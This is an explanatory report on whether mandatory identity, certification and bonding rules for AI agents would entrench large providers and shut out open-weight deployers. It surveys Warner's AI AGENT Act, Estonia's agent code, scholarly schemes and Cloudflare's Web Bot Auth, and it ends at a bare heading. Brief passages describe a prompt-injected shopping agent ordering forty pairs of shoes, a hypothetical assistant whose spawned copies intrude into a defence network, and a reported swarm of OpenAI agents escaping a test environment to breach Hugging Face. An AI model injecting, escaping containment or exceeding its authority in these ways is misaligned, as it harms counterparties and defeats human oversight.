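# Would Mandatory Identity for AI Agents Entrench Large Providers and Exclude Open-Weight Deployers?

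## What is an agent identity, and what would make it mandatory?

An agent identity is a verifiable identifier that links an AI agent's actions to a record of who is responsible for them. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little step-by-step human direction. Governments, scholars and internet companies have proposed that agents should carry such an identity, pass a certification or be backed by a bond, so that victims and investigators can trace harm to a responsible person. Such rules could also favour the large companies that sell agents over the people and firms that run openly available models themselves.

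Suppose a shopper asks Muse, Meta's assistant, to buy a pair of running shoes. Meta develops the model, runs it on its own servers and keeps the shopper's account, so a shop with a complaint knows which company to write to. A neighbour downloads a free model, runs it on her own computer under OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to tools such as a browser, and asks it to buy the same shoes. The shop receives these requests from a home internet connection and has no company to ask about them.

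Retailers can still refuse a large provider's agent. Amazon banned Muse while the e-commerce company Shopify welcomed it, according to Goswami's *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026). *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Walmart admits approved agents within limits that the customer sets. But Meta can seek approval once for all its users, while the neighbour would have to seek it just for herself.

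Meta is the provider here, meaning a company that develops a model and sells access to it or to agents built on it. The neighbour uses an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download, run and modify. The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work, whether on a provider's service or on its own machines. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. A travel agency that uses an agent to book flights for its customers is a deployer with many principals. The neighbour is both deployer and principal.

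The difference between ordinary software and an agent is a matter of degree. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, included a system only if it could do most of a task on its own, make at least three tool calls without help, change something in its environment and cope with loosely worded instructions. A legal identity requirement would need a similar threshold to avoid covering ordinary software that makes purchases, such as a script that reorders printer ink.

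*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the strongest closed ones. It also divides the work of identifying agents among four parties. The model's developer documents the model's origin and signals changes to it, the agent's developer builds the system that issues credentials, the deployer keeps those credentials up to date, and the cloud platform ties them to a trusted machine. A large provider can do most of this in-house. The neighbour uses no cloud platform, and her model's developer doesn't know she is using the model.

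### Identity, certification and bonds

Discussions of agent rules often conflate three requirements. Identity shows who is responsible for an agent, certification shows that the agent or its maker meets a standard, and a bond ensures that money is available to cover claims over the agent's actions.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe "identity binding", which means authenticating a legal identity, such as a person's or a company's, and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to number plates, which tie cars to drivers through a registry. The link need not be public. An intermediary can hold the name and release it only for legal action, or disclose only that a real person is responsible. Industry has mostly been stricter. According to *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), the leading vendors register every agent, tie it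 to a verified sponsor and treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline.

An identity is not evidence that an agent behaves well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that current methods authenticate a container, such as a token or a certificate, without examining the model inside, its instructions or what it is about to do. For example, a correctly identified shopping agent can read a web page on which an attacker has planted instructions (a prompt injection) and order forty pairs of shoes. The shop then knows whom to pursue, but it still has to deal with the unwanted order.

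Certification is a third party's statement that an agent, or the organisation behind it, meets a standard. Chan and colleagues list claims a certificate might contain, such as which tools an agent can access, how much autonomy it has and how it handles sensitive data. A certificate's value depends on the certifier. They cite TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, often without carrying out any checks. A 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Chan and colleagues add that certifying companies does little if many users modify and run their own agents. Even so, under S. 5051, a US Senate bill, a certificate would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

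A bond is money, or a guarantor's promise of money, that goes to injured parties or the state if the agent causes harm or breaks rules. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares deposits for AI agents with the performance bonds that insurers and sureties write for building contractors. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) built a working version, described in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*. The company that operates an agent registers a promise that a program can check, such as that an assistant will email only the addresses on a list, and locks a reserve in a blockchain contract. Software records and signs each of the agent's actions. A user who spots a breach files a claim with a small deposit, and the contract pays if an independent adjudicator confirms the breach from the record. In their example, each breach pays 0.1 ether from a reserve of 1 ether, so the reserve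 covers ten claims and later claimants must wait until it is refilled.

Across three sets of test tasks, the system found at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained violations, and in 79.8% once the agents recorded permissions and actions in a structured form. It pays only people who took part in the session, and only for breaches that need no interpretation. It also assumes that nobody has tampered with the recording software, which is a safer assumption for a company's servers than for a machine whose owner can change every program on it. A funded bond does not establish who the principal is or whether the payout would match the loss.

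### How a signature ties a request to a name

Most proposals rest on public-key signatures, the method by which browsers already check websites. The procedure runs as follows.

1. The deployer's software generates two linked numbers. The private key stays secret. The public key can go to anyone, because there is no practical way to compute the private key from it.
2. The deployer gives the public key to an issuer, the body that grants, records and revokes identities. The issuer checks who the applicant is and enters the key beside the name in a registry, or signs a certificate that pairs the two.
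3. For each message, the agent's software computes signature = Sign(private key, message). If anyone alters a single character of the message, the signature no longer fits.
4. The verifier, meaning the website, platform, bank or other counterparty that checks the identity, looks up the public key and computes Verify(public key, message, signature). The answer is yes or no.
5. The verifier also checks whether the issuer has revoked the key, as it should after a theft or a breach of the rules.

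Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) sketch a national registry of this kind in *How to Count AIs* and expect a check to take milliseconds. In their design, the holder of the main key can also issue limited tokens that, for example, let one copy of an agent spend up to $100 and another only view settings. The bank or shop checks the signature and the limit together.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the message. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three attacks: altering an identifier in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections and signatures address the first two. The third is harder to stop because anyone who copies the key can sign as its owner. Stopping it requires a further link between the identifier and the particular output.

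This arithmetic doesn't depend on who made the model or how rich the deployer is, so an old laptop can sign a request as validly as a data centre can. If open-weight deployers are at a disadvantage, the cause must be what the issuer demands before it registers a key, which issuers the verifier chooses to trust, or a requirement for extra proof about the software itself.

### What the identifier names

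An identifier can point at quite different things, and the choice decides which questions it can answer.

| The identifier names | Typical form | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | A signed grant of authority from a customer | For whom the agent is buying | Whether the agent kept to the errand |
| The deployer | A company's registration number tied to a public key | Whom to contact or sue | Which of the deployer's agents acted |
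| The model | A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the parameters | Which release the deployer declares | Who ran it, and with what instructions |
| The running instance | A short-lived certificate for one process | Which execution sent the request | Who answers for it, unless the issuer recorded a name |

Of these, the model is the weakest for tracing harm. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of two agents from the same release, which share a hash, so the hash cannot distinguish them. With an open-weight model, everyone who downloaded the file has the same hash. A declared hash also does not prove that the declared model is running. That requires attestation, which is cryptographic evidence, often from special hardware, of which software or model is running.

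In the 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues want identifiers for instances, which they define as roughly one user's session with its history. Two sessions of the same model can behave differently because a user gave bad instructions in one of them or an attacker hijacked it. Chan and colleagues would attach the user's own identity only where the stakes are high.

Arbel and colleagues draw a different distinction, between "thin" and "thick" identity. In their story, set in 2030, a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection. The copies enlist cheap open-weight helpers and an outside service, and somewhere in the chain a program uses default passwords to enter a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, the helpers no longer exist. Thin identity would tie the intrusion to a human principal, while thick identity would establish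 which AI entity acted, where an entity is a lasting unit with coherent goals that the law could penalise directly.

They argue for thick identity because thin identity is not always enough. The person behind an agent may be abroad or bankrupt, and even a careful owner cannot watch every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. The law can punish a murderous employee as well as a negligent employer, and they want it to be able to punish agents as well as their owners. They also cite an opposing view from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who thinks the key question is how to allocate rights and duties among human beings.

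The dispute matters for competition because the two kinds of identity differ in cost. Thin identity needs one check on a person and one key. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues propose a new type of company that identifiable humans own and AI systems run. They consider the cost of registering and funding each company useful because it discourages the creation of unnecessary ones, but a small deployer would have to pay that cost to enter the market. They expect these companies to become coherent and law-abiding, based on an argument about incentives and selection that has so far not been tested in a trial. A rule that aims at compensation or prosecution can start with thin identity.

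### Three routes to a mandate

A legislature can require deployers to register their agents and present the agents' credentials, or pay a penalty. Senator Warner's office (2026), for example, has outlined a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted agents. A duty on deployers alone is hard to enforce because the state must first find the unregistered deployers, whom it lacks the means to trace.

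The law can instead require verifiers to refuse unidentified agents, much as banks must establish who their customers are. Arbel and colleagues would impose both duties, and suggest that a business that fails to check might share liability for the harm an agent causes. They doubt that market pressure alone would get agents identified. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it; a dishonest agent can present false credentials; some buyers and sellers both prefer secrecy; and others would rather not ask who they are dealing with. These are good reasons for some kind of duty, but they don't settle how broad it should be. A business that faces liability for admitting a harmful agent, and little penalty for turning away a legitimate one, will tend to refuse doubtful cases.

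A dominant company can create a private mandate, without any law, by making a requirement unavoidable. Chan and colleagues foresaw in 2024 that large corporations could press for identifiers by refusing to deal with agents that lack them, and the retailers' decisions in 2026 show that shops are willing to choose among agents. In November, Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) still listed Amazon among the sites that block agents. Schemes for signing an agent's web traffic, such as Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, make it easier for sites to admit some agents and block others.

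The 2024 paper recommended only limited experiments, in which services would stay open to agents without identifiers. It also warned that, unless identifiers are easy to obtain, people who run their own systems could be "locked out of services" or forced to rely on a company that runs agents for them.

### What entrenchment and exclusion would look like

Exclusion here means that verifiers or issuers turn away deployers of open-weight models who behave no worse than other deployers. Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives established firms over entrants, beyond any difference in quality or safety. Either can occur without the other. A rule might shut out hobbyists while dozens of mid-sized firms thrive, or it might admit everyone but impose costs that only large firms can easily bear.

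Refusal rates are the most direct measure of exclusion. A researcher could send matched errands, with the same task and the same conduct, through a provider's agent and through a self-run open-weight agent, before and after a rule takes effect. If r is the share of requests that verifiers refuse, the effect of the rule is

(r_open − r_provider) after − (r_open − r_provider) before.

Sites outside the rule would serve as a control for other changes over the same months. A site that bans every outside agent refuses both kinds equally, so the gap there is zero however many shoppers it turns away. The refusal rate therefore matters as well as the gap, as do the share of applicants that issuers reject and the time and money a successful application takes.

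If mandatory identity entrenched large providers, providers' prices for a completed errand would rise relative to their costs, fewer new firms would start to offer agents, and the leading providers' share of agent transactions would grow and stay high after the initial rush to comply. A high share on its own would prove little, because Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied already relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini, at the end of 2025. A change would count as evidence against an identity rule only if it followed the rule and did not occur where the rule did not apply.

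Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones, so their deployers could lose ground for reasons unrelated to identity. A cleaner comparison would run the same open-weight model on a large company's servers under that company's identity and on the deployer's own machine. If shops accept only the hosted copy, or if deployers switch from their own machines to renting the same model from a large host after a mandate takes effect, model quality cannot explain the change.

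## Which rules have been proposed, and whom would they oblige?

None of the main proposals for agent identity is law yet. Two bills, the AI AGENT Act in the US Senate and the Estonian government's agent code, would each create an official register and cover only some uses of agents. The American register would list whoever operates or offers an agent, while the Estonian one would list the person the agent acts for. Legal scholars have sketched schemes that could cover almost every agent.

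### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The Senate record lists him as the only sponsor, and the bill is before the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Warner presents it as a competition measure. It would oblige the largest online platforms to admit outside agents. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), this would let start-ups compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms.

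That access requires registration. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* explains that the register is meant to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the quiz app through which Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

Under the U.S. Senate draft, whether an agent's operator must register depends on which platforms the agent uses. The draft covers platforms that had more than 50 million U.S. customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, including social media, online shops, personal finance and AI services. An agent that shops on Amazon would be covered, but one that visits only a local shoe shop's website, or tidies files on its owner's computer, would not.

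Even large platforms would only have to maintain an interface for agents, and operators would only have to register before their agents use it. Many self-run agents don't need such an interface, because they control an ordinary browser and click through a site under their owner's login. Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) points out that the bill does not address this arrangement. A person who sends OpenClaw to buy shoes through her browser would therefore probably have no duty to register. She would also have no right to use the agent on the platform, which could go on blocking it.

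The draft puts the duty to register on any "custodial user agent provider", a much wider category than companies that develop models. It covers any entity that operates or offers such an agent, expressly including "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". To use the official entrance, someone with one agent on one laptop would thus have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, just as Meta would for Muse.

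This clause burdens people who run their own agents, but it also makes the new access rights available to them. The draft gives users a right to delegate to an agent only if its provider has registered. If individuals could not register, only customers of companies would have those rights.

It is less clear whether the clause remained unchanged in the bill Warner introduced. According to DWT's summary, the July text keeps the June draft's scheme of registration, certification and deregistration. The summary does not mention people who operate their own agents, and it describes the bill as assuming that consumers will get agents from third-party providers. The duties of a self-operator are therefore best read as those in the June draft.

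#### What registration would involve

The draft leaves most of the procedure to the FTC. The agency may let applicants register by self-attestation, declaring for themselves that they meet the terms. The FTC or a certifier it recognises must then evaluate the application within 180 days. The agency could also set special terms for some kinds of business, such as a narrower scope of access where money is at risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would identify or write technical standards, including a way for platforms to verify an agent's identity and registration status.

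It is uncertain whether an agent could work during those 180 days. The U.S. Senate draft makes registration the condition of access and places the evaluation afterwards, so a hobbyist might only have to submit a self-attested application to start. But the Office of Senator Mark Warner describes a system quick enough to "approve" new services, which sounds more like permission in advance. If so, she could wait half a year before her agent could make a purchase, and the draft attaches no consequence to a late decision by the FTC.

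The number of applications could also be a problem. If ten thousand people ran OpenClaw for themselves, they would file ten thousand applications, and somebody would have to evaluate each one. OpenClaw's maintainers might try to register on behalf of their users, since the definition also covers an entity that "offers" agents. The maintainers would then have to take reasonable measures to ensure that those agents comply, even though the agents run on machines the maintainers do not control and use models that the users choose and can modify.

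The draft would also affect privacy differently depending on who runs the agent. If a shopper uses Muse, the federal register would name Meta, which would keep her details in its own customer files, but if she runs an agent at home, the register would name her. The platform may know her from her account in either case, but she would have to tell the government that she uses an agent only if she runs it herself. The draft does not specify which personal details an applicant must give or which of them the FTC would publish.

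#### Duties, certificates and penalties

Under the U.S. Senate draft, registered operators take on duties like those of a trustee. An agent must protect its user's data, must not profit at the user's expense, and must act with ordinary prudence. It must also keep real-time records of its actions and get the user's express permission before passing authority to an agent that someone else operates. No contract or consent form can waive these duties.

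These duties make sense between a company and its customers. A person who runs her own agent would owe most of them to herself, such as being loyal to herself and keeping records for her own inspection. Two could still cause her trouble. Her software must produce the records, and if her agent hands part of an errand to a helper on a stranger's server, that helper must be subject to the same duties, which she may have no way to check.

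Certification would be optional. A recognised certifier would have to publish standards at least as strict as the statutory duties and reassess the agents periodically. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single agent provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue, but it could recognise one that draws a quarter of its income from each of four large providers. A certificate would create a legal presumption that its holder complies, so companies that can afford one would enter any dispute in a stronger position than those that can't.

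The platform may deny access to an unregistered operator's agent, and using the interface without registering would breach the Act. The FTC would treat breaches as unfair or deceptive practices and, when it sets a fine, count each affected user as a separate violation. This method favors self-operators over companies, because a self-operator has one user and a large provider may have millions.

A platform could set its own privacy and security standards and refuse even registered agents that fail them, though the operator could appeal to the FTC. The home user would therefore have to satisfy both a federal agency and the platform, which may sell a competing agent.

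The FTC could also remove an operator from the register, which the Office of Senator Mark Warner expects to happen after repeated violations. Removal applies to the operator rather than to a particular agent, so one decision could cut off a lone hobbyist or every customer of a large company. An agency may well hesitate to remove a large company for that reason.

#### Criticisms of the bill

Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers University, doubts that the FTC is independent enough for the task. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she explains that the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter (2026) upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. She singles out registration as a provision that may assume more independence than the FTC has.

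Her objection applies more strongly to a register than to ordinary enforcement. An agency usually has to prove a case to punish a company, but if access depends on prior approval, it may be able to keep an applicant out just by not acting on the application. Large AI companies would face this pressure too, but they have lawyers and lobbyists to resist it.

Goodman also thinks the technology is not ready. Reliable records of an agent's goals and reasoning do not yet exist, though it seems reasonable to ask for them, and where many agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. Loyalty is also hard to verify, since an agent that honestly misjudged its user's wishes can look much like one that favoured a seller. She does not regard these problems as fatal if public institutions have the capacity to improve auditing methods. But they make it unclear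 what the FTC or a certifier would evaluate in those 180 days. Evaluators who cannot test an agent's loyalty directly may fall back on company policies and paperwork, which a home user is unlikely to have.

According to DWT, the draft bill also does not allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent exceeds its authority. If a hijacked agent orders forty pairs of shoes, the register would help the shop find the operator but would not settle who pays for them. The bill assigns the wider problem of fraud and mistakes to a working group of federal agencies.

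The bill also would not have covered the incident that Warner cited when he introduced it. In July, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that a swarm of agents had broken into part of its systems, and OpenAI then reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. DWT treats the incident as evidence that FTC registration is relevant. But these were not shopping agents with a customer's permission, and a duty to register before using an official interface would not have applied to them because they got in through software vulnerabilities.

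### Estonia's agent code

Estonia's initial plan was broad, with Prime Minister Kristen Michal backing "AI ID codes" in June 2026 for agents that act for people, companies or other organisations (Estonian Government, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, 2026). The codes would let a user limit an agent to, for instance, viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a set amount, without giving it access to everything the user can do online.

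The first version of Estonia's bill would have let both individuals and companies register agents, and each person could have registered several. By October the plan was narrower. *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026), relaying the public broadcaster ERR, reports that only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each, and that the government would assess the results before going further. Liina Vahtras, who promotes the narrower plan as economy minister, had called in September for closing the "accountability gap" before businesses rely on agents (*Before we power businesses with AI agents*, 2026). The narrower plan postpones registration for businesses.

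The code would link an agent to a person in a shared register, where the authorities could check whom the agent is acting for. Vahtras said the code would not give agents identities of their own, but would help people distinguish themselves from machines that act in their name. This is what Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. It differs from the American scheme because it identifies the principal and not the company that built the agent.

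That choice puts open-weight users on an equal footing with everyone else, at least on paper. An Estonian who runs a downloaded model at home and one who subscribes to a large provider's assistant would both register one code in their own names. The published plan makes no distinction by model or machine. The limit of one agent could be awkward for both users, since anyone with separate agents for shopping and email would have to choose which gets the code. Firms of any size that run their own agents would have to wait.

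The draft also makes registration voluntary. Reports mention no penalty for people who don't register and no duty on shops to ask for a code. As it stands, the draft would exclude nobody, but registration could become mandatory in practice if Estonian banks or shops admitted only agents with a code.

Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, sent 11 pages of objections. It called the proposal incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, argued that registration alone does not make an agent secure. He wants agents to have authentication and signatures about as strong as those of the national ID card or its mobile equivalents. According to Daily Baltic, he warned that overall security could fall if people gave wide powers to agents with weaker protection.

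Ansper is right that a bare code proves little, because anyone who learns it can repeat it. A signature would fix that, but signing at the level of an ID card is hard for an agent that acts on its own. Estonians enter a PIN to sign with their card, and an agent that works while its owner sleeps can't wait for her to enter one. Somebody would have to keep a key that the agent can use alone, and the rules for storing that key could matter more to home users than registration itself.

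The government still allowed only 12 days for consultation on the bill, which practitioners, state bodies and lawyers criticized while the other ministries kept silent, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in the Russian-language Estonian business newspaper Деловые ведомости. No ministry had approved the draft by the deadline, and the only government body that had was the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and the government.

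Estonia's cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but it becomes law only if parliament passes it. Teige's *Estonia's Code for AI* (2026) describes it as an amendment to the Public Information Act that would let people register an agent code. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reports that supporters called the plan a bold step, while critics called it a publicity stunt.

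### Broader schemes from legal scholars

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, has proposed a registration regime that would also penalise buyers who do not check that an agent is registered. This penalty, like the duty on verifiers that Arbel and colleagues favour, would mean the state does not have to search for unregistered agents. Hadfield leaves open how the regime should treat businesses that download open weights.

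That gap is hard to close because a penalty on buyers depends on a sale, in which the buyer can ask the seller for proof of registration. A business that downloads a model and builds its own agent has no seller to ask. The regime could require the business to register, which would be close to how the American draft treats self-operators. Or it could put the duty on whoever released the model, who doesn't know what the business will do with it.

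Arbel, Goldstein and Salib ask for considerably more. They propose the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a company with human owners and AI management. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court in its own name, so an injured party could pursue the company's assets as well as look for its owners. Under the full version, a home user would have to form and fund a company before her agent could do business. Their lighter version would apply only in high-risk domains. It would presumably not cover an errand to buy running shoes, but it would cover small firms that use open-weight agents in high-risk fields, along with the large providers.

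### European law already on the books

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is in force, but it does not require agents as such to carry an identity. Providers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must register them in an EU database. People who deal directly with an AI system must generally be able to learn that it is one. Neither rule gives a shop a way to find out whose agent has placed an order.

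The Act also treats private users differently than Warner's draft does. Its definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity. Someone in Lyon who sends a self-run agent to buy shoes would not have to register, while someone in Virginia who used the new interface for the same errand would count as a provider under Warner's draft.

| Rule | Status and scope | Who registers, and who checks | If unregistered | A person running an open-weight agent at home |
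|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act (June draft) | Senate bill, not law; agents that use the access interface of platforms with over 50 million US customers | Anyone who operates or offers such an agent; the FTC or a certifier evaluates | The platform may refuse access, and the FTC may act | Registers as a provider |
| Estonia's agent code | Cabinet-approved bill, not law; one agent per individual at first | The person for whom the agent acts; authorities consult the register | No penalty reported | May register one code |
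| Hadfield's regime | Scholarly proposal; agents generally | Agents need registration; buyers verify it | Penalties for buyers who fail to verify | Open question for businesses that download weights |
| A-corp | Scholarly proposal; agents generally, or only high-risk domains in the lighter version | Human owners form a company; counterparties verify it | Penalties, and possible shared liability for counterparties | Forms a company, unless the lighter version exempts the task |
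| EU AI Act | Law; registration for most high-risk systems only | Providers of those systems, in an EU database | Fines | Nothing, for a personal shopping agent |

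## Who decides today which agents a website lets in?

No law yet requires agents to identify themselves, but many websites already choose which ones to let in. That choice involves three decisions: whether a request comes from a particular sender (recognition), whether that sender behaves honestly (trust), and whether to serve the page or accept the order (admission). Different organisations can make each decision. The internet's standards body is working on an open method of recognition, companies such as Cloudflare keep lists of agents they trust, and the website makes the final decision on admission. People who run their own agents can easily make them recognisable, so those agents are more likely to be shut out by a trust list or a site's own policy than by a failure of recognition.

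### How a site recognises an agent

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up pages and filters out attacks. In May 2025 the company proposed a method called Web Bot Auth because the existing ways to identify automated visitors worked badly. A program can include its name in the "User-Agent" line of a web request, but that name can be false. Sites can check the sender's internet address instead, but Cloudflare pointed out that several users or companies may share one, and addresses also change. A separate password for each site would work, but no developer can arrange one with every site on the web.

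Under Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its requests. Suppose the neighbour who runs OpenClaw owns a web domain and publishes her public key there in a small file called the key directory. When her agent requests a page from a shoe shop, her software signs the shop's domain name together with the address of her directory. It then adds three lines to the request. One holds the signature, another lists what the signature covers, when it expires and which key produced it, and the third, Signature-Agent, points to her directory. The shop, or a network provider that handles its traffic, fetches the public key from the directory or uses a saved copy, and checks that the signature matches the key and has not expired. The shop's policy then determines what happens to the request.

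She doesn't need anyone's permission for any of this. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method, which is designed to work without earlier contact between the agent and the site. The agent's identifier is the web address that holds its keys, so she can replace a key without losing the reputation attached to the address.

Because of this openness, Web Bot Auth does not by itself make an agent traceable to a person. Meunier and Major leave it to the site to judge who operates the agent and whether anyone authorised the request, and they accept that an operator can abandon one address and start again under another. An honest agent can use the method to build a record of good conduct, but a shop left with forty unwanted pairs of shoes may learn only a domain name from the signature.

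The method's weaknesses affect large and small operators alike. A minimal signature covers the shop's domain but not the page or order, so anyone who captures it can reuse it for other requests to that shop until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend limiting signatures to 24 hours, and they let agents sign more of the request. They provide no way to revoke a stolen key. The owner can delete it from the directory, but sites will keep accepting it until their saved copies expire.

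Privacy is a bigger problem for the neighbour than for Meta. The draft advises operators to tie keys to a company, a role or a product, because a key tied to one person can be used to track her. An operator who is her agent's only user cannot really follow that advice, because the agent's address also identifies her. Shops that compared their records could track the agent from site to site by that address, even if she changed the key every week.

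#### Where the standard stands

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the method. In September 2026 the group adopted Meunier and Major's text as its first document, according to specification.website's *Web Bot Auth*. The text is now the group's project, although Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth* charter had called for finished specifications by April 2026, but the text is still a draft and its details may change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity already publish keys.

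The charter covers how to recognize agents but not whether to trust them. It expressly excludes "tracking or assigning reputation to particular bots" and authenticating the person behind an agent. The IETF's *DRAFT Charter* reflected concern about gatekeepers. It stated that the design should not introduce new "choke points" and called for particular attention to barriers that new bot clients might face. The approved charter is milder and calls on the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to publish guidance on the openness of the web.

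Meunier and Major add that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most requests carry none, and that their document gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned visitors differently. Sites can ignore this, because a technical standard can describe how to check a signature but cannot stop a shop from serving only agents it has heard of.

### Who keeps the list of trusted agents

A small shop has no time to check every domain that signs a request, so it will probably rely on somebody else's list. Cloudflare launched one in late August 2025 with a category it calls "signed agents". Lee's *The age of agents* gives three conditions for inclusion: end users generally direct the agent, the infrastructure or remote browsing platform it uses signs the requests, and the agent complies with Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and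 Anchor Browser. The last two supply browsers for other people's agents. A site on Cloudflare's network could then apply one rule to the whole group.

Operators apply to Cloudflare's bot directory through a form in their Cloudflare account, and Cloudflare decides whether to admit them. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* describes the process, in place since August 2026. Applicants declare what their bot does, how it uses the pages it reads, and whether they run it themselves or carry traffic for other companies. Software checks that the entry is not a duplicate, that the name is distinctive enough, and that the claimed proof of identity is valid. Bots that pass can enter the directory right away, while Cloudflare's staff review the doubtful ones. Rejected applicants now see the reason and can try again. Previously, operators had to email support to learn whether anyone had reviewed their application.

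The neighbour can fill in a form and set up a working signature, but could not meet a minimum traffic requirement. An older version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, partly because Cloudflare has to find a bot in sampled traffic before it can confirm anything about it. An agent that buys one person's shoes twice a year will never make that many requests. Laxman does not mention a minimum among the new checks, so Cloudflare may have dropped it. If the minimum still applies, it excludes personal agents for their low traffic, however well they behave.

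The directory also seems better suited to products than to individuals running their own agents. Laxman writes that it contains "hundreds of bots", and annual submissions have grown about sevenfold since 2023. The automated checks would help if thousands of individuals applied, but site owners might not learn much from a list of thousands of private agents.

#### What Goose proves

Goose is the best evidence that open projects can get onto such a list, since it was in the first cohort. Block, a payments company, released it as open-source software and designed it to run on the user's own machine.

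It is less clear what this does for somebody who downloads Goose. Lee does not explain how a copy on a laptop would sign its requests. If every copy contained Block's private key, any user could extract it and sign as Block. If each user made her own key, Cloudflare would not recognize it, and each user might have to apply. Requests could instead pass through a server that Block controls, which would protect the key but make the user dependent on Block. Goose also had a large company to approach Cloudflare on its behalf, and a volunteer project may not.

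Goose also shows little about open-weight models, because Cloudflare's conditions concern the browser and the signature, not the model. This could help the neighbour, since the obstacle would then be her home browser. She could keep an open-weight model on her own computer and rent a browser from Browserbase, whose signature Cloudflare already recognises. She would have to pay for it, and Browserbase's servers would handle her errands.

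### The quarrel over Cloudflare's list

The main criticism of signed agents is that a private company can build its own allow-list on an open signature format. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, considers the signature the right tool but objects to what Cloudflare has built around it. Operators must apply to Cloudflare and meet its policy and traffic minimum, and they drop off the list if their traffic goes quiet. He grants that this is quality control for Cloudflare's paying customers but calls it gatekeeping for everyone else, because new or niche agents start at a disadvantage if the most widely accepted mark of good conduct comes from one network's registry. He wants directories that no single verifier controls. Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, raises a similar worry about an index of agents that Cloudflare verifies and approves.

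Cloudflare answers in part that its list does not decide admission. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore define a "Verified" bot as one that declares itself honestly and does not abuse the trust it has earned. Bots that abuse that trust lose the status, and each site remains free to admit or refuse any bot.

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) also proposes a way for others to compete with the company's list. A registry would be a text file of web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone could write one and host it anywhere or send it by email. Cloudflare compares these registries to the free lists of internet addresses that website owners already share. A university could curate a list of research agents, for example, and a site could import several lists. Each agent could also publish a card with its operator's name, a contact address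 and the rate at which it expects to send requests.

The proposal would answer much of Nemethi's complaint if sites used it. Publishing a list is easy, but a list matters only if verifiers consult it, much as certificate issuers depend on the browsers that accept them. A shop that already uses Cloudflare has Cloudflare's directory in its dashboard. To use another list, it would have to find one, judge its curator and set it up. In October 2025 Cloudflare offered a demonstration for a separate web server program and said it was working to bring registries into its own products. The format is also still not part of the document that the working group adopted, and the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) was a separate draft in June.

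Neither side has produced evidence that settles the matter. Nemethi argues from the structure of the programme and gives no examples of well-behaved agents that Cloudflare turned away. Laxman reports faster reviews, but not how many applicants succeed or whether small ones fail more often. Cloudflare could start to fill this gap by publishing its rejection rates by size of operator.

### How sites refuse agents they recognise

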